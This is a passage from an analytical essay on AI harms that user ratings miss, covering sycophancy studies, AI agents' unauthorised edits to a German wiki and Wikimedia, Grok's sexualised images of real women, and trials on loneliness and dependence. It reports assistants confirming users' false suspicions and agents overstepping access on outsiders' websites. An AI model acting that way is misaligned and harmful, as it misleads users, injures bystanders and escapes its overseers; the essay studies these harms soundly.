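The GPT-4o case covers one bad week, but Sharma and colleagues looked for a related kind of harm in ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a person "disempowered" in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has this effect. A model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating.

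Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the conversations, which all took place in one week of December 2025. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that 0.076% of a hundred million conversations a day would still be 76,000, if other assistants and their users behave like Claude and its users. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations on personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software.

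The assistant usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them, and it seldom invented anything. In some of the worst conversations, a user suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and the assistant confirmed the suspicion in capital letters over dozens of exchanges. The user then added further suspicions, and the assistant confirmed those too.

The researchers analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across all subject areas, so the explanation can't just be that people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

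The researchers also picked out cases where the harm seemed to have happened. The ratings divided:

| What the conversation suggests | Thumbs-up rate against the average |
|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user made a value judgment that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| The user took an action that went against their values | Much lower |

Part of this split comes from the definitions. Signs of a distorted action include regret, as when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who already regret what they did are unlikely to click thumbs-up, so low ratings are to be expected. Signs of a distorted belief include users saying that the assistant had opened their eyes, or ending a relationship or filing documents because of what they now believed. Most of these users expressed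 no regret, and they rated the conversation highly because they thought they had learned something.

Developers can learn from ratings about harm that users recognise while they are still in the conversation. But if a user sends the message, loses a friend over it and never returns to that chat, no rating will reflect the harm. A user who acquires a false belief and is grateful for it will leave a misleadingly high rating.

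The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it can't be traced to a particular response. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a franker reply. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the data cover only one assistant. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people like these conversations *because* they are disempowering. It is much stronger evidence that ratings fail to reveal the problem, since, as Sharma and colleagues argue, conversations that users found unpleasant for this reason should score below average.

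Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose over the year. One explanation the researchers consider is a change in who rates. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down over a broken answer, and potentially disempowering conversations make up more of the rated sample. A developer's ratings could then rise while the mix of rated conversations got worse.

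Developers can train on a preference model's scores instead of raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind that helps to train Claude, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts chosen because they tend to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples of them. As the samples grew, the share of disempowering replies among those selected would rise if the preference model favoured such replies and fall if it scored them lower than others.

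The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This is an improvement on the raw user ratings, because users favoured such conversations while the preference model was roughly neutral. Training against this model would still leave the problem unchanged. The artificial prompts don't represent normal use. The classifier that identified disempowering replies was also inconsistent, and sometimes labelled two replies with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". That noise could hide a real preference in either direction, though the researchers suspect that the true effects are smaller than measured.

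### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) directly tested whether agreeable answers change people, which observational data can't show.

The researchers first measured how agreeable current systems were. They gave eleven models questions about personal advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average. Across all the material, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was thus an extreme form of behavior found in other widely used models.

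Then came three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems do, and the other version did not. The effects of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale, were as follows:

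| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People rated the agreeable chatbot higher than the other one, even though it made them less willing to apologise, and they were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who compared the two in an A/B test would pick the agreeable one.

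When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box about willingness, so this result deserves some weight. Whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like made no difference to participants' judgments. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

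The effects shrink as the experiments get closer to real life. In the live chat, agreement reduced willingness to make amends by about half a point, or 10%. One group got endorsement and the other got disapproval, with no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the criticism making people more contrite. The researchers found that participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement anyway. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so the assistant may have been correct to tell some participants they were in the right.

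The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported only the first and third of these experiments. The second gave the same result with new participants, so it is a partial replication by the same team. A test in other countries would be more informative, since the standard for who was in the wrong came from an American-leaning website. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single session, so they don't show how months of such conversations affect people.

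### When users want agreement

The discussion so far treats the user's pleasure in praise as an error, which is open to question. People pay coaches for encouragement, choose friends who take their side, and sometimes want to complain about their boss without hearing the boss's point of view. An adult who knows that the assistant is flattering them and enjoys it has made no mistake. Their thumbs-up measures what they wanted, and a developer who overrules it is being paternalistic.

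The evidence partly supports this. In the Claude conversations, users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they got and seldom argued with them. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and they say deference isn't harmful in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice gives up some control and is usually better off. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly conceded that no single default personality could suit everyone, and it promised users several to choose from.

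But people in these conversations often ask "am I wrong?", which is pointless if the answer is always no. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured this perception, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement affected them. Those participants valued the praise because they took it for an outside opinion, and would presumably have valued it less had they known that the chatbot would agree with almost anything.

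That suggests separating preferences from errors by telling people what they are getting and seeing whether they still want it. Someone who selects a setting labelled "always take my side" has made an informed choice for themselves, though not for the sister in the quarrel. A thumbs-up for agreement that the user mistook for advice is not an informed choice. Cheng and colleagues told participants whether a reply came from a human or an AI, but not that it had been written to agree with them. An experiment that also told them this would show how much of the higher rating remains.

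Even informed consent would not settle every case. A user who believes that intelligence services are following them doesn't see the assistant's agreement as flattery, so a menu label warning of flattery would do little for them. The users who regretted their messages did want a script when they asked for it, but an hour later wished they had written their own. An ordinary thumbs-up button doesn't distinguish between users who want encouragement, users who mistake encouragement for impartial judgment, and users who will later regret what they asked for.

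## Harm to people who are not users

The sister in the quarrel never used the chatbot. If the call doesn't come, she is unlikely to guess that an assistant had a part in it. Economists would call harm like hers an external cost, a loss that a deal imposes on someone outside it. The usual example is a steelworks whose neighbours breathe its smoke. A survey of its customers, who like the price, would miss the harm to the neighbours.

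The same person can be a user of one AI system and a non-user of another. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every evening can rate the recipes, but when an employer's software screens their job application, they are a non-user and cannot rate the screening.

### How ratings can improve while the total gets worse

Suppose a system has 1,000,000 users, each of whom gains 1 unit of welfare from it, and that it costs 300,000 other people 5 units each. Then:

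1,000,000 × 1 − 300,000 × 5 = −500,000

An AI system could benefit each of its million users yet do more harm than good overall because it harms 300,000 other people. Its ratings would be good, and even collecting one from every user would not reveal the problem, because the developer would not be asking the people who were harmed.

Now suppose an update makes the system better at what users want from it. Each user's gain rises from 1 to 1.2, and each outsider's loss rises from 5 to 6. The users' total gain rises to 1,200,000 and the outsiders' total loss to 1,800,000, so the net result falls to −600,000. An A/B test would still favour the update. For example, a system that writes more convincing messages is more useful to everyone who sends them, including swindlers, and more harmful to the people the swindlers write to.

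With these numbers of people, and a gain of 1 unit per user, the total turns negative once each outsider loses more than about 3.3 units. A developer knows how many users it has and can roughly estimate their gain, but it usually has no figure for how many outsiders lose something or how much they lose.

The sum is flawed because it lets one person's enjoyment cancel another person's injury. If the system hurt only 100,000 outsiders, the total would be plus 500,000, but each of them would have lost the same 5 units and received nothing in return. A positive total does not make up for the harm to someone whose face appears on a faked nude photograph. The arithmetic shows only that good ratings are not enough to tell whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

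AI systems can also benefit people who don't use them, and user ratings miss those benefits too. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people negotiated in groups with one of three kinds of AI help: an advisor, a coach, or a delegate that acted for them. Only the delegate increased the total value of the deals, but people preferred the advisor, so a developer that followed its users' preferences would have dropped the delegate. In games with delegates, players who didn't use the AI gained 21.6% more than players in all-human games, and did better on average than the players who used it.

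### Who gets hurt, and why they don't complain

A user can deliberately harm someone with an AI system, for instance by making a sexualised picture of a classmate. A user can also harm someone by relying on the system in good faith, for instance when deciding whom to interview. Or the system can act on someone's property without any user asking it to, as when an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) writes on a stranger's website.

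Users have little reason to report these harms. A harasser who asks for a picture receives it, and an employer who gets a shortlist never meets the good candidate it left out. If an agent acts on its own during a test, there may be no user to report the harm.

The injured person often has no account with the developer and may not know that AI was involved. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleges that employers using its screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. His allegations grew out of a pattern he saw across many employers. Someone turned down for a single job would have had no basis for such a claim, and each employer saw only a tool that reduced the number of applications it had to review.

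False statements about people can be just as hard for their subjects to discover. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary contained an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and published nothing, but a more trusting reader might have decided never to work with Walters, and he would not have found out why. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company.

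Volunteers who maintain free software lose time to poor bug reports written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor ones, many evidently written with AI. Such a report takes minutes to produce, but finding out that the bug doesn't exist can take hours. The person who submitted it may have been very pleased with how professional it looked. The maintainers know the reports waste their time, but they can seldom tell which company's model wrote one, so they have no obvious place to send a complaint.

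People can reasonably choose not to complain about small losses. If a bad report wastes half an hour of someone's evening, and finding the right developer and describing the problem would take an hour, complaining only adds to the loss. If the same thing happens to 300,000 people, they lose 150,000 hours in total, or about 75 years of full-time work, and perhaps none of them complains.

### Six weeks of deleting pages

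DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, shows how a person can notice a problem immediately without word reaching anyone who could stop it. Anyone can edit the site, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI began using it as a message board. Estimates of how much they posted range from over 15,000 edits to nearly 20,000 posts.

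These agents were apparently in training or testing, not part of a consumer product. Seetharaman and Satter, in the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, say the agents concentrated on technical questions of the kind that companies use to train and test their models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also describes evaluation tasks. Customer feedback could not have helped, because no customers were involved. The case also falls slightly outside iterative deployment as its supporters describe it, since the harm reached an outsider without a release.

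According to Business Today (2026), a moderator first noticed the posts, which looked like spam, on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand, working every evening for six weeks. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report from the German agency dpa, adds that the agents posted faster than the site's administrator could delete their posts.

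Noticing the failure took at most about a month, which is fairly quick for a site that almost nobody visited. Tracing it was harder. About half of the agents' accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone can choose a username, and a volunteer clearing out spam has no particular reason to believe one. The least is known about reporting. On 9 September, four days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode, Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts the wiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that the company had not been in touch (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

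The connection became public because Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents and found the posts in late August. They restored the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and server logs pointed to Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

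It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known for weeks before the story appeared. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and they took this to mean that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI took around two months to detect the problem, and the public learned of it after about four. The company would then have found the problem on its own, presumably through its records of the agents' activity, without any help from the moderator's evening work.

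OpenAI defended itself partly on grounds of scale, saying its wider review had so far found nothing that matched the severity or scale of the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In its public statement, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), it acknowledged that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing unintended behaviour and said the industry had no clear standard for this. The damage to DseWiki was modest, and Satter and Seetharaman describe the agents' conduct as in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. But a developer that investigates or discloses only severe incidents will pass over small losses that add up across many sites.

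The number of sites is uncertain. After the first story, other people began to search, mostly by matching odd usernames and strings of text. One researcher counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, though all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports more cautiously that most of the finds amount to a handful of posts and that volunteers haven't traced most of the new sites to any company. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, and another was a hobbyist site about text-editing software, some twenty years old. None of the owners of these obscure sites answered Reuters, and it is quite possible that some of them still don't know, because nobody is watching an abandoned website.

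A large organisation can at least investigate for itself. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (Wikimedia Foundation, 5 October 2026) describes how the nonprofit behind Wikipedia looked for such activity and found it. According to the report, OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits, nearly all in test areas that ordinary readers don't see; made some failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool; and sent millions of automated requests for data. The Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

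The requests may have contributed to a partial outage of one of Wikimedia's query services in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* notes that OpenAI has not independently verified this. Someone whose query failed that day would probably have blamed Wikimedia, if they blamed anyone. Even with its own security staff, the Wikimedia Foundation could say only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's, and it complained about how much effort it took to identify them. It asks AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. That would help with tracing, which at DseWiki took outside researchers and confirmation from the company.

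### Why the Grok images came to light quickly

Non-users sometimes speak up about harm, as they did in the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or see-through clothing. The harm became international news within weeks. That was much sooner than the reasoning so far would suggest, since the people in the pictures hadn't used Grok and the users who asked for the pictures had got what they wanted. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and X announced restrictions later that week.

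Unusually, the women in these images could often notice the harm and trace it to its source immediately, whereas this took months at DseWiki. Grok posted many of the images publicly, often as replies beneath the original photograph, where the woman who had posted it would see them. She needed no expertise to recognise her own face or to know that the picture was a violation. The reply also came from Grok's own account, so she knew which system had made the image.

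Because the replies were public, other people could also investigate them without her help. A journalist could search for the replies, count them and ask xAI about them. Nobody had to get hold of a private chat or persuade a victim to come forward. The harm also fitted categories that police, regulators and the public already knew, especially where the pictures showed children, so a regulator didn't have to work out whether this was a harm before it could start investigating.

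The same harm is hard to see without these features. If a teenager makes such a picture in a private app and shares it in a group chat, the girl in it may hear of it late or never, and will probably not know which app he used. The developer sees a completed request and no sign that the user was dissatisfied. Pictures that people made privately with Grok were no easier to find. The Grok case therefore shows that outsiders can report harm quickly when a system's output is public, carries the system's name and depicts the victim. It gives little reason to expect the same when a screening tool ranks an applicant 200th, because a low rank has none of those features.

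The pressure on X came from the people in the pictures, the press and governments, so the case doesn't show that user feedback catches this kind of harm. A developer that looked only at how often people used the image feature and whether they came back to it could have counted those weeks as a success.

### Products that people use and would rather not have

In the cases so far, the injured person can be identified, at least in principle. Non-users can also be harmed by pressure to start using a system. That pressure distorts the usage figures too, because some of the people under it become users.

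*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. It defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pushed to use because others use it, although they would prefer it not to exist. To find out whether TikTok and Instagram are traps, the researchers asked two questions with real money at stake. The first was how much a student would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The second was how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together.

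| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users need to quit if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
| Share of non-users who would pay something for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |

The first row corresponds to what a company can observe. People use the app, would miss it, and would want $55 to stop. In the third row, the same people give the opposite answer, because the first question assumes that everyone else keeps using the app. A student who quits TikTok alone misses whatever their friends are talking about, but misses much less if their friends quit too. In an earlier paper in the *American Economic Review*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that the standard measure of consumer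 benefit is positive for the two platforms but turns negative once it includes the harm to people who stay away.

The result for Instagram users is fairly weak, at $6, and fewer than half of them (46%) would pay to be rid of it. In the money questions, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The researchers stress that the two measures are highly correlated, but correlated measures can still differ greatly in level, so the exact size of the trap is doubtful. The students are also not typical of all users. Only 5% of them wanted a world without maps apps, however, so they weren't simply inclined to reject any app.

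The pattern does not seem limited to social media. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer a new model every other year rather than every year. These answers involved no money, so they deserve less weight than the ones that did.

The closest counterpart for AI concerns homework. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers, most of them in the United States. Each parent stated the most they would pay for a $60 three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. They answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state were using AI.

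Parents would pay about $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used the product. Between the lowest and highest of the four situations, the amount rose by about $11, or more than 60%, although the subscription was the same. In a follow-up experiment, telling parents that more teenagers used the product did not significantly change how good they thought it was, which counts against the idea that they were simply learning from other families' choices.

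The researchers told some of the parents about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. In the first experiment, this warning changed the parents' beliefs considerably but had almost no effect on what they would pay. It did increase support for a ban. Of the parents who had read the warning, 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, compared with 44% of those who had not. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer, at about 20%, was that the child would otherwise fall behind.

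A child without AI loses out when classmates use it, at least in marks that depend on rank. Nobody is misusing the AI, and each family's decision makes sense given what the others do. The developer sees subscriptions rising and would naturally take this as approval.

The evidence for a trap is weaker here than for TikTok, though. The journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues), argues that competition can spread a technology "even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban". Without the warning, most parents in the first experiment did not want a ban. The question about a ban also involved no money, whereas the students had to put a price on everyone quitting. And only about half of the people who started the survey passed a test of the payment rules, so the remaining parents were a rather select group. The study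 gives good evidence that other people's use raises demand for AI, but only suggestive evidence that users would prefer that the product did not exist.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who adopt AI for routine work form a habit and keep using it for tasks where it does harm. Access to AI can then lower total welfare even though it is useful for the routine work. The model can't show whether real habits are strong enough to have this effect.

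### Whether others speak for non-users

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that user ratings aren't expected to protect bystanders, and that developers will hear about harm to non-users if they pay attention to courts, newspapers and regulators. This reply has considerable merit. Somebody did eventually speak up in each of the documented cases above. These channels also influence developers more than ratings do. OpenAI officials had reportedly known about DseWiki for weeks without saying anything in public, and the company acknowledged it one day after Reuters published its story.

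But the time they take varies enormously. The GPT-4o update is included here for comparison, since there the users themselves were the people affected.

| Case | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | About three days after the release began | Within days |
| Grok images, around the turn of 2026 | People on X, including those in the pictures | Not established | Within weeks |
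| DseWiki, from May 2026 | A moderator, on 2 June | Perhaps two to three months after it began | About four months after it began |
| Wikimedia, activity including May 2026 | Wikimedia's own investigators | Not established | About five months after the May outage |

The table has too few cases to give an average lag, and it includes only harms that somebody discovered. Harms that are still hidden would have longer lags.

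The channels also depend on one another. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its agents on 9 September, drawing on *The New York Times* and the discovery of the wiki posts. The press had relied on a few researchers, who had relied on a wiki that keeps a public copy of every edit, including deleted pages. OpenAI had also sent the European Commission an incident report, but Nolan notes that the Commission would not say when it had arrived. If the agents had picked a site that permanently erases deleted pages, the researchers might have found nothing, and the senator's office would have had less information for its letter.

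A lawsuit also requires a person who knows of the injury, can connect it to a particular system, and has lost enough to justify suing. Walters knew what ChatGPT had produced about him, and he still waited about two years for a ruling, which went against him. The DseWiki moderator lost tens of hours of unpaid time, and few lawyers would take that case. For losses of this size, the practical alternatives are a journalist who happens to be interested or a developer that looks for the harm itself. The developer is far better placed, since it has records of what its agents did and doesn't have to guess from usernames.

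## Slow effects on belief, skill and dependence

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft an awkward email to her landlord. The draft is polite and firm, and she sends it. After a year of doing this with every awkward message, she finds it hard to write one herself, although none of the drafts was bad. The harm is cumulative because it comes from the whole year of use.

Suppose a woman has a chatbot write her drafts for a year, and her own writing gets worse. A lawyer and a writing teacher could read every draft and find nothing to correct, and removing any one draft would make almost no difference to how well she writes now. Other harms can look similar but can be traced to a single conversation or mistake. If the chatbot talks her into leaving her job and she regrets it two years later, the harm arrives late, but a developer who found that conversation could see what went wrong. If a draft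 cites a housing law that doesn't exist, a lawyer could point to the mistake even though she missed it.

### Why nobody complains about slow change

A rating usually covers one answer or one conversation, and each can seem fine while harm builds up over months. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for assistants optimised for well-being, argues that one-off comparisons of replies reveal a lot about how good a reply seems at once but little about later regret, hardened beliefs or over-reliance. Even a developer that learned of the later harm would struggle to train on it. Suppose a user has 200 conversations in six months and then reports feeling worse. The developer would have to work out which conversations contributed, if any did, when most of the user's life in those months took place elsewhere. Engineers call this a credit-assignment problem. Developers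 tend to fall back on plentiful signals, such as ratings and return visits.

User feedback can also miss effects that appear only across many users. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with those ideas as more creative, but these stories also resembled one another more. Each writer saw only her own story, which had improved, so she had no reason to rate the model poorly. The experiment covered a single sitting, so it can't show whether people's writing grows more alike over the years.

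Users who compare their lives now with their lives before may still miss a change, because their standard of comparison can shift too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial comparing people who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot and people who used a neutral one. Those with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and participants were also less satisfied with their real conversations. Someone in that position will rate the chatbot well and see any problem as lying with their friends.

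Developers can normally find effects that users don't notice by comparing people who have a product with people who don't. This comparison becomes less reliable once almost anyone can use the product, because the people who still avoid it are unusual and have friends and colleagues who use it. An A/B test doesn't solve this, because it can't detect effects that both versions share. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which every participant used ChatGPT. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people, but without a group that didn't use ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the season explained both changes.

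### How many people, and for how long

Researchers can get round much of this by assigning people at random to use a chatbot or not, and measuring both groups later. The number of people they need depends on the size of the effect. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there), each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

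people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary.

Suppose that using a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations after two weeks, and that the effect grows in proportion to time:

| Length of trial | Effect by the end | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.0036 | about 1,230,000 |
| 2 weeks | 0.01 | about 157,000 |
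| 4 weeks | 0.02 | about 39,000 |
| 26 weeks | 0.13 | about 930 |
| 52 weeks | 0.26 | about 230 |

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The hypothetical effect would be less than a hundredth of a point after two weeks and a tenth of a point after six months.

Doubling the length of a trial cuts the number of people needed to a quarter, because the effect doubles and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Total participation also falls, from about 314,000 person-weeks in each group for the two-week trial to about 24,000 for the six-month one.

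Large developers have enough users for either. Two groups of 157,000 would together make up about 0.04% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. But an ordinary A/B test includes no question about loneliness, and a company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to keep testing the old one for half a year.

A longer trial makes the effect easier to detect only if the effect keeps growing. If it levels off at 0.02 after a month, researchers will need 39,000 people in each group however long they wait. Long trials also lose participants. Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 finished. At the same completion rate, a six-month trial would have to recruit about 2,400 people for each group to end up with 930. If people who feel worse are more likely to drop out, the result will also look better than it should.

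### What trials lasting weeks have found

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT for a month through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or free conversations. The 981 people who finished used it for about five minutes a day. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. This adjustment is questionable, though, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of random assignment.

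Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is probably the trial's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied the chatbot's manner in finer steps. Each of 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of an open model every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cool and formal to openly friendly, with humour, simulated feelings and interest in the user. The researchers set the manner by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, which made it harder for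 participants to talk the chatbot out of it. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the friendlier versions with the cooler ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100 except in the last row:

| Measure | Average difference | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from about 11 points to 4 |
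| How helpful it was | +0.2, within chance | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the friendlier versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the friendlier versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | No clear effect after a single conversation |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | No clear effect after a single conversation |
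| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | No clear effect after a single conversation |

People enjoyed the friendly versions less as the weeks went by but found it harder to part from them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking and wanting diverging, a much milder form of a pattern known from addiction. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A developer that trains on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later. Asking users about their satisfaction after a month would correct that error but would not reveal the attachment, and a developer looking at return visits could easily mistake the attachment for success.

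The row on consciousness has the best evidence here that repeated use can change an opinion. Participants changed their views about AI in general, not just about the chatbot they had been using, although most still believed that AI is not conscious. One conversation had no clear effect, so a test of single conversations would have missed the change.

The null result for emotional health is fairly precise. Its uncertainty range, −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, rules out a large effect within a month. It doesn't rule out the hypothetical effect in the power calculation, which would be only 0.02 standard deviations after one month but 0.13 after six.

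Kirk and colleagues also assigned people to discuss either their emotions or British politics. After a month, the emotions group had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotions group was no worse off than people who had had only one conversation, while the politics group had improved. So the emotional conversations may have done no harm but missed a chance to help, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

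The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 American participants. Some used no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, on subjects where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the chatbot and from those close to them, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their satisfaction with real social contact from 5.70 to 5.51. It had no clear effect on how much time they spent with others, how well understood they felt by other people, or how ready they were to admit they might be wrong.

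Both effects it found were about 0.2 standard deviations. With about 340 people in each group, the formula gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.21 or larger, although repeated measurement increases power. Estimates that only just pass a significance test tend to be too large, so the true effects may well be smaller. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted, which fits an immediate effect of flattery about as well as one that builds up. The group without AI answered surveys only at the start and the end, so the weekly results can't be compared with it.

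Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The Google DeepMind team tested the effects of letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations or giving it a profile of the user. Most changes in how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed came with repeated use, whether or not it knew anything about the person. Repeated use is therefore worth studying in its own right, but this trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The team also designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, about eighty times the size the invented effect would reach after five days.

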